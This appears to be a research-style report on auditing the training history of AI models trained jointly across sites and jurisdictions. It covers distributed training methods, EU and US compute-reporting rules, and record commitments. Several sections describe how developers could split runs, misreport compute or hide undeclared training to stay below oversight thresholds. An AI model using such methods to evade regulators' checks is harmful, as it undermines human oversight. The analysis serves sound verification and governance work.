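# Verifying the training history of a model trained by several parties in different jurisdictions

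## How several parties train one model, and what an audit of it has to establish

The training history of an AI model is the full account of how its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, were produced. It covers the starting weights, the data, the procedure, the amount of computation and, where several organisations took part, every point at which they combined their work. Verifying that history means checking the account against evidence, so that a regulator or a customer need not take the developer's word for it. When one company trains a model in one building, it holds all the evidence, and the auditor's main difficulty is getting honest access to it. If organisations in different countries train a model together, each has only part of the evidence, and quite possibly nobody, including the organisers, has ever seen all of it.

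Developers have two main reasons to spread a training run across sites. The first is that a single site may not have enough power, cooling or floor space. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a Tom's Hardware report from a 2026 supercomputing conference, puts modern clusters at more than 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that do the training) and describes how these limits push operators to link buildings, campuses and even regions. The second is cost. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Covenant-72B* that pooling cheaper machines from many contributors over ordinary internet links opens large-scale training to groups that could not finance a giant data centre.

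### The parts of a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters) to improve its predictions. At each step, the software takes a batch of tokens from the training data, has the model predict each next token, and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. An optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

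AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, updates each weight using two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state. The optimizer state matters for an audit because two machines with identical weights and an identical batch will take different steps if their optimizer states differ. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, therefore has to hold both the weights and the optimizer state. For a model of 100 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the weights take up 400 gigabytes and the optimizer state 800 gigabytes.

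The unit for training computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A standard estimate is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. The six comes from a simple count. In producing a prediction, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and working backwards to the gradient costs about twice as much again. The estimate leaves out some parts of the model's arithmetic and anything the chips compute twice, so it describes the useful work that a run of this size needs, and the chips will have executed somewhat more.

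### Training apart and merging now and then

In ordinary training on many chips, the chips exchange gradients at every step so that they all hold the same weights. This requires very fast connections. Alternatively, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while, and the copies are then averaged. This is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of updating a model's weights using randomly drawn batches. Federated averaging, a closely related method used in work on privacy and mobile devices, has each participant train on data that stays where it is.

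Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. Earlier work had mostly merged every 20 steps or fewer, and they stretched the interval to 500. The simplest version, in which everyone stops and waits for the merge, runs as follows. Let $\theta^{(t-1)}$ be the shared weights at the start of round $t$. Each site $i$ copies them and makes $H$ local steps on its own data with AdamW, ending at $\theta_i^{(t)}$. It then reports its site update, which is the starting weights minus the final ones:

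$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}.$$

A coordinator averages the updates from all sites, giving site $i$ the weight $p_i$ (in DiLoCo every site counts equally):

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \sum_i p_i\, \Delta_i^{(t)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

The coordinator treats this average as if it were a gradient, which is why the papers call a site update a pseudo-gradient, and feeds it to a second optimizer. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum here. With a momentum factor $\mu$ and a step size $\alpha$, the merge is

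$$v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)}\right).$$

The coordinator sends $\theta^{(t)}$ back to the sites, and the next round begins.

Suppose a single shared weight is 1.00, and three sites count for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the average. The first site moves the weight to 0.90, the second to 0.94 and the third to 1.05. Their updates are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.05, and the weighted average is 0.058. Without momentum and with a step size of one, the new shared weight is 0.942. Somebody who sees only the sequence of shared models can work out the average but not the three updates, since infinitely many combinations give the same result. With momentum, the new weight also depends, through $v$, on the updates of every earlier round, so an auditor cannot recompute a merge without the coordinator's own state.

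The method works well, at least at the scale of the original tests. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters with eight workers, merging every 500 steps, and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of data and computation with an exchange at every step. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, was 15.02 for DiLoCo and 15.30 for the conventional run. Increasing the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The evidence for larger models comes from later work, such as the scaling study *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), and from the runs described below. Newer variants, including the one proposed in *Streaming DiLoCo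 with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), continue computation while updates are being sent, which complicates the record, as a later section discusses.

Douillard and colleagues gave the workers either random shares of the data or shares that differed distinctly in character, and the resulting models were of similar quality. They also found almost no loss of quality when they started from random weights instead of a partly trained model. This robustness is useful to engineers, but it suggests that an auditor can learn little from the finished model's quality about which party trained on which data, or which weights the run started from.

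### Who takes part

The same algorithm can run under very different arrangements. For an audit, who is responsible for each part of the training probably matters more than the algorithm. A party is an organisation that carries out part of the training and is responsible for it. It may have many sites, which are places where chips train a copy or a part of the model.

The simplest arrangement is one firm with several sites. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B across two Oracle data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites split 3,072 chips evenly and reached more than 96 per cent of the throughput of a single site with the same number of chips. The round-trip time between them was 21 milliseconds. They synchronised gradients across the link, so this was conventional training, without DiLoCo's long stretches of independent work. Lockwood's *multicluster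 training* cites press coverage of a similar case, the training of Google's Gemini across several data centres. In a run like NVIDIA's, an auditor deals with one company under one legal system, and that company can order every site to keep the same records. But Oracle owned the machines, so some of the evidence, such as power draw or chip use, would have to come from Oracle.

A consortium is a group of named parties under contract. The contract can oblige each party to keep records, to admit an auditor and to pay if the records turn out to be false. It cannot override the law of the country where a party sits, for example on trade secrets or personal data. Of the publicly described runs, INTELLECT-1 is closest to this arrangement. Lidin and colleagues, who use it as a comparison, describe a model of 10 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, which by the formula above takes $6\times10^{22}$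 FLOP. Up to 14 nodes with 112 chips in all took part, and they merged their updates every 100 steps. The organisers admitted only contributors on an approved list. An auditor can use such a list to identify whom to question, but unlike a contract, it need not oblige anyone to answer.

Anyone with suitable hardware can join an open network of volunteers. The main example is Covenant-72B, which its makers call the largest collaborative training run over globally distributed machines so far. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Contributors, each expected to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. A blockchain coordinated the contributors and rewarded them for useful work, and an automatic validator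 chose which updates to merge (a later section covers its checks). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considered the result a standard model that would have pleased its users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a little old-fashioned in 2026.

The Covenant report counts at least 70 participants. This is a lower bound because the count is of identifiers on the blockchain, and an identifier can change hands. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the public record how many parties took part in this run, let alone which countries they were in.

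An auditor needs to know who ran each cluster and under whose law, and the distance between clusters doesn't establish either. Core Automation, which The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes as a laboratory that wants to automate its own research, reportedly carried out a run in November 2026 across clusters about 9,000 miles apart. If the company controlled both, the run involved one firm with two sites. The distance also doesn't establish that a border lay between them, since Paris and the French territory of New Caledonia are more than 10,000 miles apart.

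### A worked example

The calculations from here on use an invented training run. Three parties under contract, each with one site, train a model of 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. By the formula, this takes $6 \times 10^{11} \times 2\times10^{13} = 1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. That is 25 times the figure for Covenant-72B, so the example assumes that the method still works at a much larger scale. Site A is in the European Union, site B in the United States and site C in a third country.

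| | Site A (EU) | Site B (US) | Site C (third country) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Tokens per local step | 20 million | 12 million | 8 million | 40 million |
| Tokens over the run | 10 trillion | 6 trillion | 4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| FLOP over the run | $6.0\times10^{24}$ | $3.6\times10^{24}$ | $2.4\times10^{24}$ | $1.2\times10^{25}$ |

The run has 1,000 rounds, and in each round every site makes 500 local steps with AdamW. A round lasts 2 hours and 24 minutes, including the exchange. A separate coordinator, which does no training itself, collects the three site updates, weights them by the sites' shares of the work (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), merges them with Nesterov momentum and sends out the next shared version. The whole run therefore has 500,000 local steps at each site, 3,000 site updates and 1,000 merges. The coordinator sees the updates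 and the merges but not the local steps or the data.

### Five claims to test

An auditor has to test five claims in an account of a training run. They concern the starting weights, the data, the procedure, the computation, and whether the account is complete.

The claim about starting weights is that training began from the stated model. That model might be a set of random numbers or an existing model with its own training history. In most of their DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues began from a model that had already gone through 24,000 of the 88,000 total steps in conventional training, so an account of only the shared part would have missed more than a quarter of the steps. At a single site, the claim concerns one file. In the worked example, it has to be checked again in each of the 3,000 rounds, because every site starts a round by loading the current shared version and later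 reports its update relative to that version. If site C loads the wrong version, through a fault or on purpose, the coordinator still receives a list of 100 billion numbers in the right format and, most likely, of a believable size. The coordinator knows which file it sent but not which one site C loaded, so somebody has to check that they match.

The claim about data is that the model learned from the stated texts, in the stated amounts, and from nothing else. A lone developer can open its storage to an auditor, but a party to a shared run, such as a hospital group or a publisher, may have joined because its texts would stay on its own premises. The coordinator then knows only what each party said it would use. In Covenant-72B, the organisers fixed what each contributor was supposed to train on by converting the texts to tokens beforehand and assigning portions from common storage. Part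 of the validator's job was to look for signs that contributors had trained on their portions. Some errors can't be found in any one party's files. If A and B have both licensed the same archive, each can have an accurate list of its own data while the model has been trained on the archive twice as often as either list suggests.

The claim about procedure covers everything that turns data into weights: the optimizer and its settings, the batch size, the number of local steps, the order of the data, and the rule for merging. Shared training adds a second layer of settings to the usual one, and settings change during a run. Lidin and colleagues describe two such changes. Participation was lower than planned, so they held the local learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. Late in training, when progress levelled off, they cut the step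 size of the merge from 1 to 0.65. Both decisions were sensible, but someone working from the original plan would not know about them.

To repeat a round, an auditor would need some information that contributors never send. In Covenant-72B, each contributor sent only the largest entries of its update and kept the rest in a local buffer to add to its next one. Each update therefore contained leftovers from earlier rounds, and an auditor with the base version, the data and the settings still could not reproduce it without that buffer and the contributor's optimizer state. A single-site run also has hidden state, but one organisation holds all of it in its checkpoints, whereas in Covenant-72B it was spread across 70 or more.

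The formula for computation needs only two numbers, but the result can still be quite uncertain, as Covenant-72B shows. The figure of $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP rests on the reported total of about 1.1 trillion tokens. The same report also gives the numbers needed to check that total: 6,190 rounds of 30 local steps, 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and an average of 16.9 contributors whose updates were merged. Multiplied out, these make 1.23 trillion tokens and $5.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about 12 per cent more. The gap may well have an innocent explanation; for instance, slower contributors may not have finished their 30 steps in the 20 minutes allowed. Both figures also leave out the work behind rejected updates. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the validator rejected more than seven of them. If all of those who submitted did their full 30 steps, the network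 used about $7.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train the model, compared with the $4.8\times10^{23}$ given by the usual formula.

Which of these figures to use depends on what the law requires, which the next section covers. The figures measure different things, and an auditor cannot read any of them from a single meter. In the worked example, each party reads its own meters, and the total is the sum of three self-reported figures. A party with a reason to report a low figure can leave something out, and the other two would have no grounds to object. Even a single firm's records may be inconsistent. NVIDIA lists its 3,072 chips as 375 machines with eight chips each, which makes 3,000.

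Completeness is the claim that nothing is missing from the record. An auditor can test the other four claims by picking entries and checking them, but that can't establish completeness, because every entry can be true even when some training is missing. Undeclared training is training that affected the model but appears in no party's record. For example, Site B might make 600 local steps in some rounds and report 500. The coordinator might merge an update from a fourth site that appears on nobody's list, which is technically simple because DiLoCo lets sites join and leave during the run. Or one party might train the finished model for another week before release.

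At a single site, an auditor has one set of chips and one period of time to account for. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the computation those chips could have done in that period, they could have done little else. In a shared run, each party can make this argument for its own site at most. A can show that its chips were busy with the declared work for 100 days, but it cannot show what C's chips did, and neither A nor C can show whether the coordinator received updates from only three sites. The contract names three parties, but it is not evidence of whether a fourth took part.

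## What must be reported, and who must report it

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States requires a developer to file a complete training history. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers to estimate a model's training computation, describe how they trained it and publish a summary of the data. The new state laws in California and New York apply only to larger models and are mostly about safety policy. They require a developer to publish its plan for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents, but not to disclose how much computation it used or which data went into which stage. An auditor will therefore usually have an official statement about training to test if the model is sold in Europe, but may have only a description of the data if it is sold only in the United States.

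### The European Union

The EU's rules depend mainly on two thresholds of training computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the lower one, $10^{23}$ FLOP. A model trained with more than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation was used to train it. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the higher threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced models in capability and therefore poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will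 base its enforcement on them.

INTELLECT-1, at about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, is below both thresholds. Covenant-72B is between them on every estimate given earlier. The worked example, at $1.2\times10^{25}$, is above both.

A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises as the model's architecture, training process, computation and energy consumption, and the data used for training, testing and validation. The company has to hand over this documentation only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, asks for it. National authorities must request it through the AI Office.

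The entries can be coarse. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a documentation form for the Act in which the developer gives the training computation and the energy in megawatt-hours, each to at least two significant figures. If a supplier of computing or hardware has not provided the information needed to estimate the energy, the developer may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information is missing. This option is presumably meant for companies that rent their chips, but a coordinator whose partners do not share their energy data could try to use it too.

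The company must also publish a summary of the training content. The law firm Paul Weiss dates the official template for this summary to 24 July 2025, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that developers must list the websites from which they took the most data. A newspaper could learn from this list that its website was a major source, but not how many times the model was trained on each article or where that training took place.

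Developers who release a model free of charge under a genuinely open licence, with its weights public, do not have to prepare the technical documentation. They still need the public summary and a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but it could well cover a model of Covenant-72B's size. If Covenant-72B's release terms meet the conditions, EU law does not require technical documentation of its training.

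A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep a running count. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it.

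In the worked example, the parties know from the start that the run will pass the threshold, so the two weeks begin before site A takes its first local step. Suppose instead that only A and B had signed at first, with a plan that came to $9.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. If C then joined on day 50 and worked at its usual rate, it would add $1.2\times10^{24}$ by the end, making $1.08\times10^{25}$ in total. C's signature would start the two weeks halfway through the run, although A and B had changed nothing. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also ask for more clarity on how certain a developer has to be that it will pass the threshold. A consortium commits its resources in a dated contract, but an open network may never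 have such a moment because its contributors come and go.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, adds that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice in the meantime, but no official standard specifies how to keep a training record that somebody else could check.

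### The United States

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to general models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they don't, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

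California's duty to report on training data comes from an earlier law. According to the California Legislature's summary, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post documentation about its training data online. The law covers systems released as far back as 2022, and the deadline for existing systems was 1 January 2026. Because it has no computation threshold, it would apply to the worked example at its original size, while SB 53 would not.

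New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the law has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so one site in the state would be enough. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership, with nothing about training. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An earlier draft provided for third-party audits, but legislators dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the department and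 the state's Attorney General will enforce the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A consortium with customers in Illinois would need to check that state's SB 315 on the same points.

For a short time, federal policy went further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, directed companies to report on training activities for models above $10^{26}$ operations and on who held the weights. It also covered large computing clusters, which it defined as machines in one data centre with fast networking between them and a theoretical peak of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second. Three sites in three countries could not have formed one cluster, however large they were together. The three sites in the worked example would have been too small anyway, since together they need a peak of about $3.5\times10^{18}$ FLOP per second if their chips reach 40 per cent of peak speed.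 In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make such reports routine, with a cluster test that also relied on fast data-centre networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Who is responsible | Training facts to report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $10^{23}$, with exceptions | Computation that directly updates the weights | Whoever places the model on the EU market under its own name; in a consortium, usually the coordinator | Process, data, computation and energy, on request; public summary of content | AI Office |
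| EU AI Act, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | All computation that adds to the model's capabilities | As above | As above, plus a notification with the estimate and the method behind it | AI Office |
| California, training-data law | None | Not applicable | Developer of a generative system available to Californians | Public documentation of training data | No check before publication |
| California, SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Original run and later modifications | Frontier developer | None (safety framework, transparency and incident reports) | Attorney General |
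| New York, RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Total training computation | Frontier developer; more duties for large ones | None (safety framework, incident reports, ownership statement) | Department of Financial Services, Attorney General |

### What counts towards the threshold

In the worked example, the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP applies to the whole model, which exceeds it, even though the largest share, A's $6.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP, does not. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer creates a model by combining or averaging weights, the computation behind all of those weights counts. The guidelines also include any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, as every merged site update does. DiLoCo merges during training, so its computation would count even if the rule on combining weights were meant only for finished models that somebody averages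 afterwards.

The same rule applies to the starting weights. If the three parties began from an existing model that had taken $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, the total would be $1.4\times10^{25}$.

Synthetic data, meaning texts that another model has written for use in training, can add a lot. Unless the texts are publicly accessible, the developer has to count the computation that went into generating them, including texts it later threw away. Suppose B uses a model of 100 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. At two operations per parameter and token, this takes

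$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

more than half of what B spends on training. It would push a run by A and B alone from $9.6\times10^{24}$ to $1.16\times10^{25}$, past the threshold, although the coordinator would see nothing unusual in B's updates. Oddly, B could take this amount out of the count by publishing the trillion tokens it kept.

It is less clear whether the computation behind rejected updates counts. In an average round of Covenant-72B, the validator rejected more than seven of about 24 updates. The guidelines don't discuss such a case, and two of their rules support different answers. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to pick the ten. But if it runs an experiment that fails and discards the results, the computation doesn't count,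 since the only benefit is what people learned. Comparing updates and merging the best resembles picking the ten samples, while rejecting an update because it arrived corrupted or too late is closer to discarding the failed experiment. For Covenant-72B, the answer doesn't matter in practice, since even $7.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP is far below $10^{25}$. It would matter in a run with the same rejection rate and $9.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP in its merged updates, because the submitted updates would total about $1.3\times10^{25}$.

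Developers may also leave out model evaluations, the training of auxiliary models and recomputation, in which chips repeat part of a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. Recomputation can add substantially to the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP for which the chips did $1.5\times10^{25}$. At the same ratio, site A's chips would execute $9.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP for its declared $6.0\times10^{24}$, and both figures would be correct. An auditor who compares a chip meter with a legal declaration has to account for the difference, and the three parties may well differ in how much they recompute.

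The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30 per cent of the reported figure. This is already generous for a single company close to the threshold. In a consortium, errors can also accumulate without anyone lying. If A, B and C each report 20 per cent too little, perhaps because they all use the same optimistic assumption, the coordinator gets a total of $9.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP and concludes in good faith that it need not notify. The true total of $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP is above the threshold, but it is only 25 per cent higher than the estimate and so within the accepted margin.

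### Who has to report

Under the AI Act, these duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. When a consortium does this, the European Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider, though it may be the consortium itself.

In the worked example, this would usually make the coordinator responsible for documenting data it has never seen and local steps it did not take. The parties hold the relevant evidence, but none of them has a reporting duty under the Act merely because it supplied updates. Their position is roughly that of a contractor that develops a model for a customer, where the Commission regards the customer who puts the model on the market as the provider. The coordinator can and should oblige the parties by contract to hand over what it needs. Otherwise, C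 may have no legal duty to answer its questions.

The responsible party may change depending on how the model is sold. If A sells it in Europe under its own name, A is probably the provider. A coordinator outside the EU that places the model on the EU market is still subject to the Act and must appoint a representative in the EU. If the consortium clearly excludes the EU from distribution but a European firm builds the model into a product there anyway, that firm becomes the provider and would have to document a training run it took no part in.

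Open networks fit these rules less well. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests calling training across several locations "distributed" if a central entity coordinates it, and "decentralised" if the community provides the computing and no central entity coordinates it. No training protocol was fully decentralised when the paper was written. Covenant-72B had organisers, who would be the obvious candidates for provider. A fully decentralised run would have no coordinator, so the Commission's usual answer would not apply, and it isn't clear that a loose group of volunteers could be a provider.

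If the provider, or somebody acting for it, continues to train the model after release, the Commission treats the training as part of the same model's life and counts the computation towards the total. An independent company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, or $4.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP in the worked example. Another week of training by C at its usual rate would use $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or 1.4 per cent of the original. If C did this on its own account, it would not become a provider, and nobody would have to add that week to the official documentation.

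The one-third rule may leave a gap when parties work one after another. Suppose A and B train and release a model using $9.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and C, acting independently, then adds $2.4\times10^{24}$. The total is $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the same as in the joint run. But C has used only a quarter of the original compute, so by the Commission's rule of thumb it does not become a provider, and A and B's model never passed the threshold. The Commission could still argue that C changed the model's capabilities significantly, which is the actual test, or that C was working for A and B all along. For the second argument, it would need evidence of how they had agreed to divide the work.

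A run ten times larger shows how the American laws apply. It takes $1.2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, of which A contributes $6.0\times10^{25}$, B $3.6\times10^{25}$ and C $2.4\times10^{25}$. In the EU, each party's share would exceed the threshold on its own. Under SB 53, the model passes $10^{26}$ and is a frontier model, but its developer is hard to identify. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. Read literally, this excludes all three parties, since none of them passes the threshold alone. It also excludes the coordinator, because merging three updates to 100 billion weights a thousand times takes a negligible amount of computation, something like $10^{15}$ operations. A court might instead treat the parties as a joint venture and add up their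 computing power, which seems closer to what the legislature wanted.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. A, B and C could each say that they trained only part of one. "Large" developers have additional duties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that size now depends on revenue, whereas an earlier version used computation. A coordinating body that the parties founded for a single run may have hardly any revenue. Unless the law attributes the members' revenue to it, the body might not count as a large developer even if it is responsible for one of the largest models in the world.

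### What a report leaves unverified

Regulators also rely on what developers tell them, a more basic problem that affects reports from a single site too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines, which include the EU and the United States, has an independent technical way to verify that developers report the amount of computation accurately or disclose all relevant runs.

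Even if one company trained the model in one building, its reports would leave much of the training history unverified. The notification gives the amount of training computation to two significant figures and explains the method. The regulator can repeat the multiplication but cannot tell from the notification whether the number of tokens was right. The public summary names large data sources but does not prove that the model was trained on them, or only on them. The technical file describes the training procedure but does not include a training transcript, so nobody could use it to repeat part of the training. The amount of computation also depends on the starting weights, and the company can declare that these were random without proving it. No document in the file can show that the file is complete.

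Even so, a single company can at least look up the answers. There are two ways to estimate computation, and the European Commission accepts either. A developer can use the formula applied so far, or it can start from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where $N$ is now the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of a chip and $U$ the fraction of that speed actually achieved. Suppose site A uses chips with a peak of $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for NVIDIA's H100, at 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days. It would then need about 1,760 of them to reach $6.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Agreement between the two estimates is one of the checks that Erben and colleagues discuss, along with protection for whistleblowers and the monitoring of large clusters.

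A single developer has all the numbers for both estimates. In the worked example, the coordinator can calculate the first estimate from the plan, assuming that the parties followed it. For the second, it needs $N$, $L$, $H$ and $U$ from each party. If C gives only a total, the coordinator cannot tell whether C measured its chips or worked backwards from the 4 trillion tokens in the contract. If C worked backwards, the two estimates' perfect agreement will be worthless as evidence.

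Adding up reports from several parties can also produce a total that is too high. Suppose C falls behind and rents some of B's chips for ten days. If B reports everything its chips did and C reports everything it paid for, the same work appears twice. The parties may also understand the question differently. If the regulator asks how much computation the model took, A could reasonably answer $6.0\times10^{24}$ for its own share or $1.2\times10^{25}$ for the whole model. If all three parties report the figure for the whole model and the regulator adds them up as shares, it gets $3.6\times10^{25}$. Omissions make the total too low and are harder to notice. For example, B may assume that the coordinator will report the computation for its synthetic data, while the coordinator doesn't know that the data is synthetic.

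### Dividing a run to stay below a threshold

So far we have assumed that the parties are honest. Kryś and colleagues are concerned about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a large run into smaller workloads to avoid oversight. The developer could rent capacity from several cloud companies and train a copy of the model at each, so that each company would see only its own part. This would be slow and conspicuous if the copies had to communicate constantly, but methods like DiLoCo require little communication. In INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues conclude that dividing a run in this way has become much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

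Splitting training between cloud companies would not legally avoid the duty to report, at least in the EU. Training compute is cumulative under Article 51, and under the guidelines, developers should include the computation behind any weights they merge. A developer who splits the worked example between three cloud companies still has a model with $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP behind it and breaks the law if it doesn't notify the Commission. California's definition of a frontier model also has no exception for work done in several places, but the argument is weaker there because it is uncertain who counts as the developer.

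This reply is right about the law, but it depends on someone being able to show which sites trained the same model. Even a regulator with the usage records of all three cloud companies would see three customers, each below the threshold and possibly under different names. The records would look the same if three unrelated firms had each trained a smaller model. To add up the compute, the regulator needs evidence that the sites worked on the same weights, such as the shared versions they downloaded, the updates they sent or the traffic between them. A cooperative consortium can preserve this evidence as it trains, but a developer that wants to stay under the threshold has good reason not to, and the regulator would then have to look for the connection from outside.

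## Fixing the record before and during training

A consortium that wants to show later how it trained its model must start keeping evidence before the first local training step, because some of that evidence is lost if nobody saves it. Each site overwrites its optimizer state at every step, and nobody can recover the random seed (the short number from which the software derives its random choices, such as the order of the data) from the finished weights. Site C could still list its training texts a year after the run, but the list would be worth less as evidence because by then the site might know what the auditor was looking for.

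Requiring the developer to commit to its data and settings before training starts addresses the second problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, explains why the timing matters. At the start of a run, the developer doesn't know what the final weights will be, so it can't pick a false set of data and settings that would produce them.

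Shavit also suggests requiring the developer to generate the starting weights with a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that an auditor can regenerate them and compare. Without this rule, a developer could report one long run as several short ones by presenting the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. If a run starts from an existing model, the consortium has to fix that model's file in the record instead.

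The parties to a shared run also have to agree on who takes part, what each may do and how the coordinator will merge their updates. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for checking that the members of a federated training run follow its rules, requires this "federation agreement" before training begins.

The parties cannot settle everything that early. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data during training, so the parties can fix only the procedure at first and must add the data round by round. Developers also rarely know the best settings until they have tried some. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers experiment freely and requires a full specification only for a run they want verified. Even then, plans change, as they did when Covenant-72B's organisers adjusted its step sizes twice. A consortium can allow for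 this by recording each change before it takes effect.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 32-byte hash. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A site can therefore publish the hash of a one-terabyte file today and hand over the file next year, and the auditor can confirm that it is the same file by hashing it again and comparing the result with the published hash.

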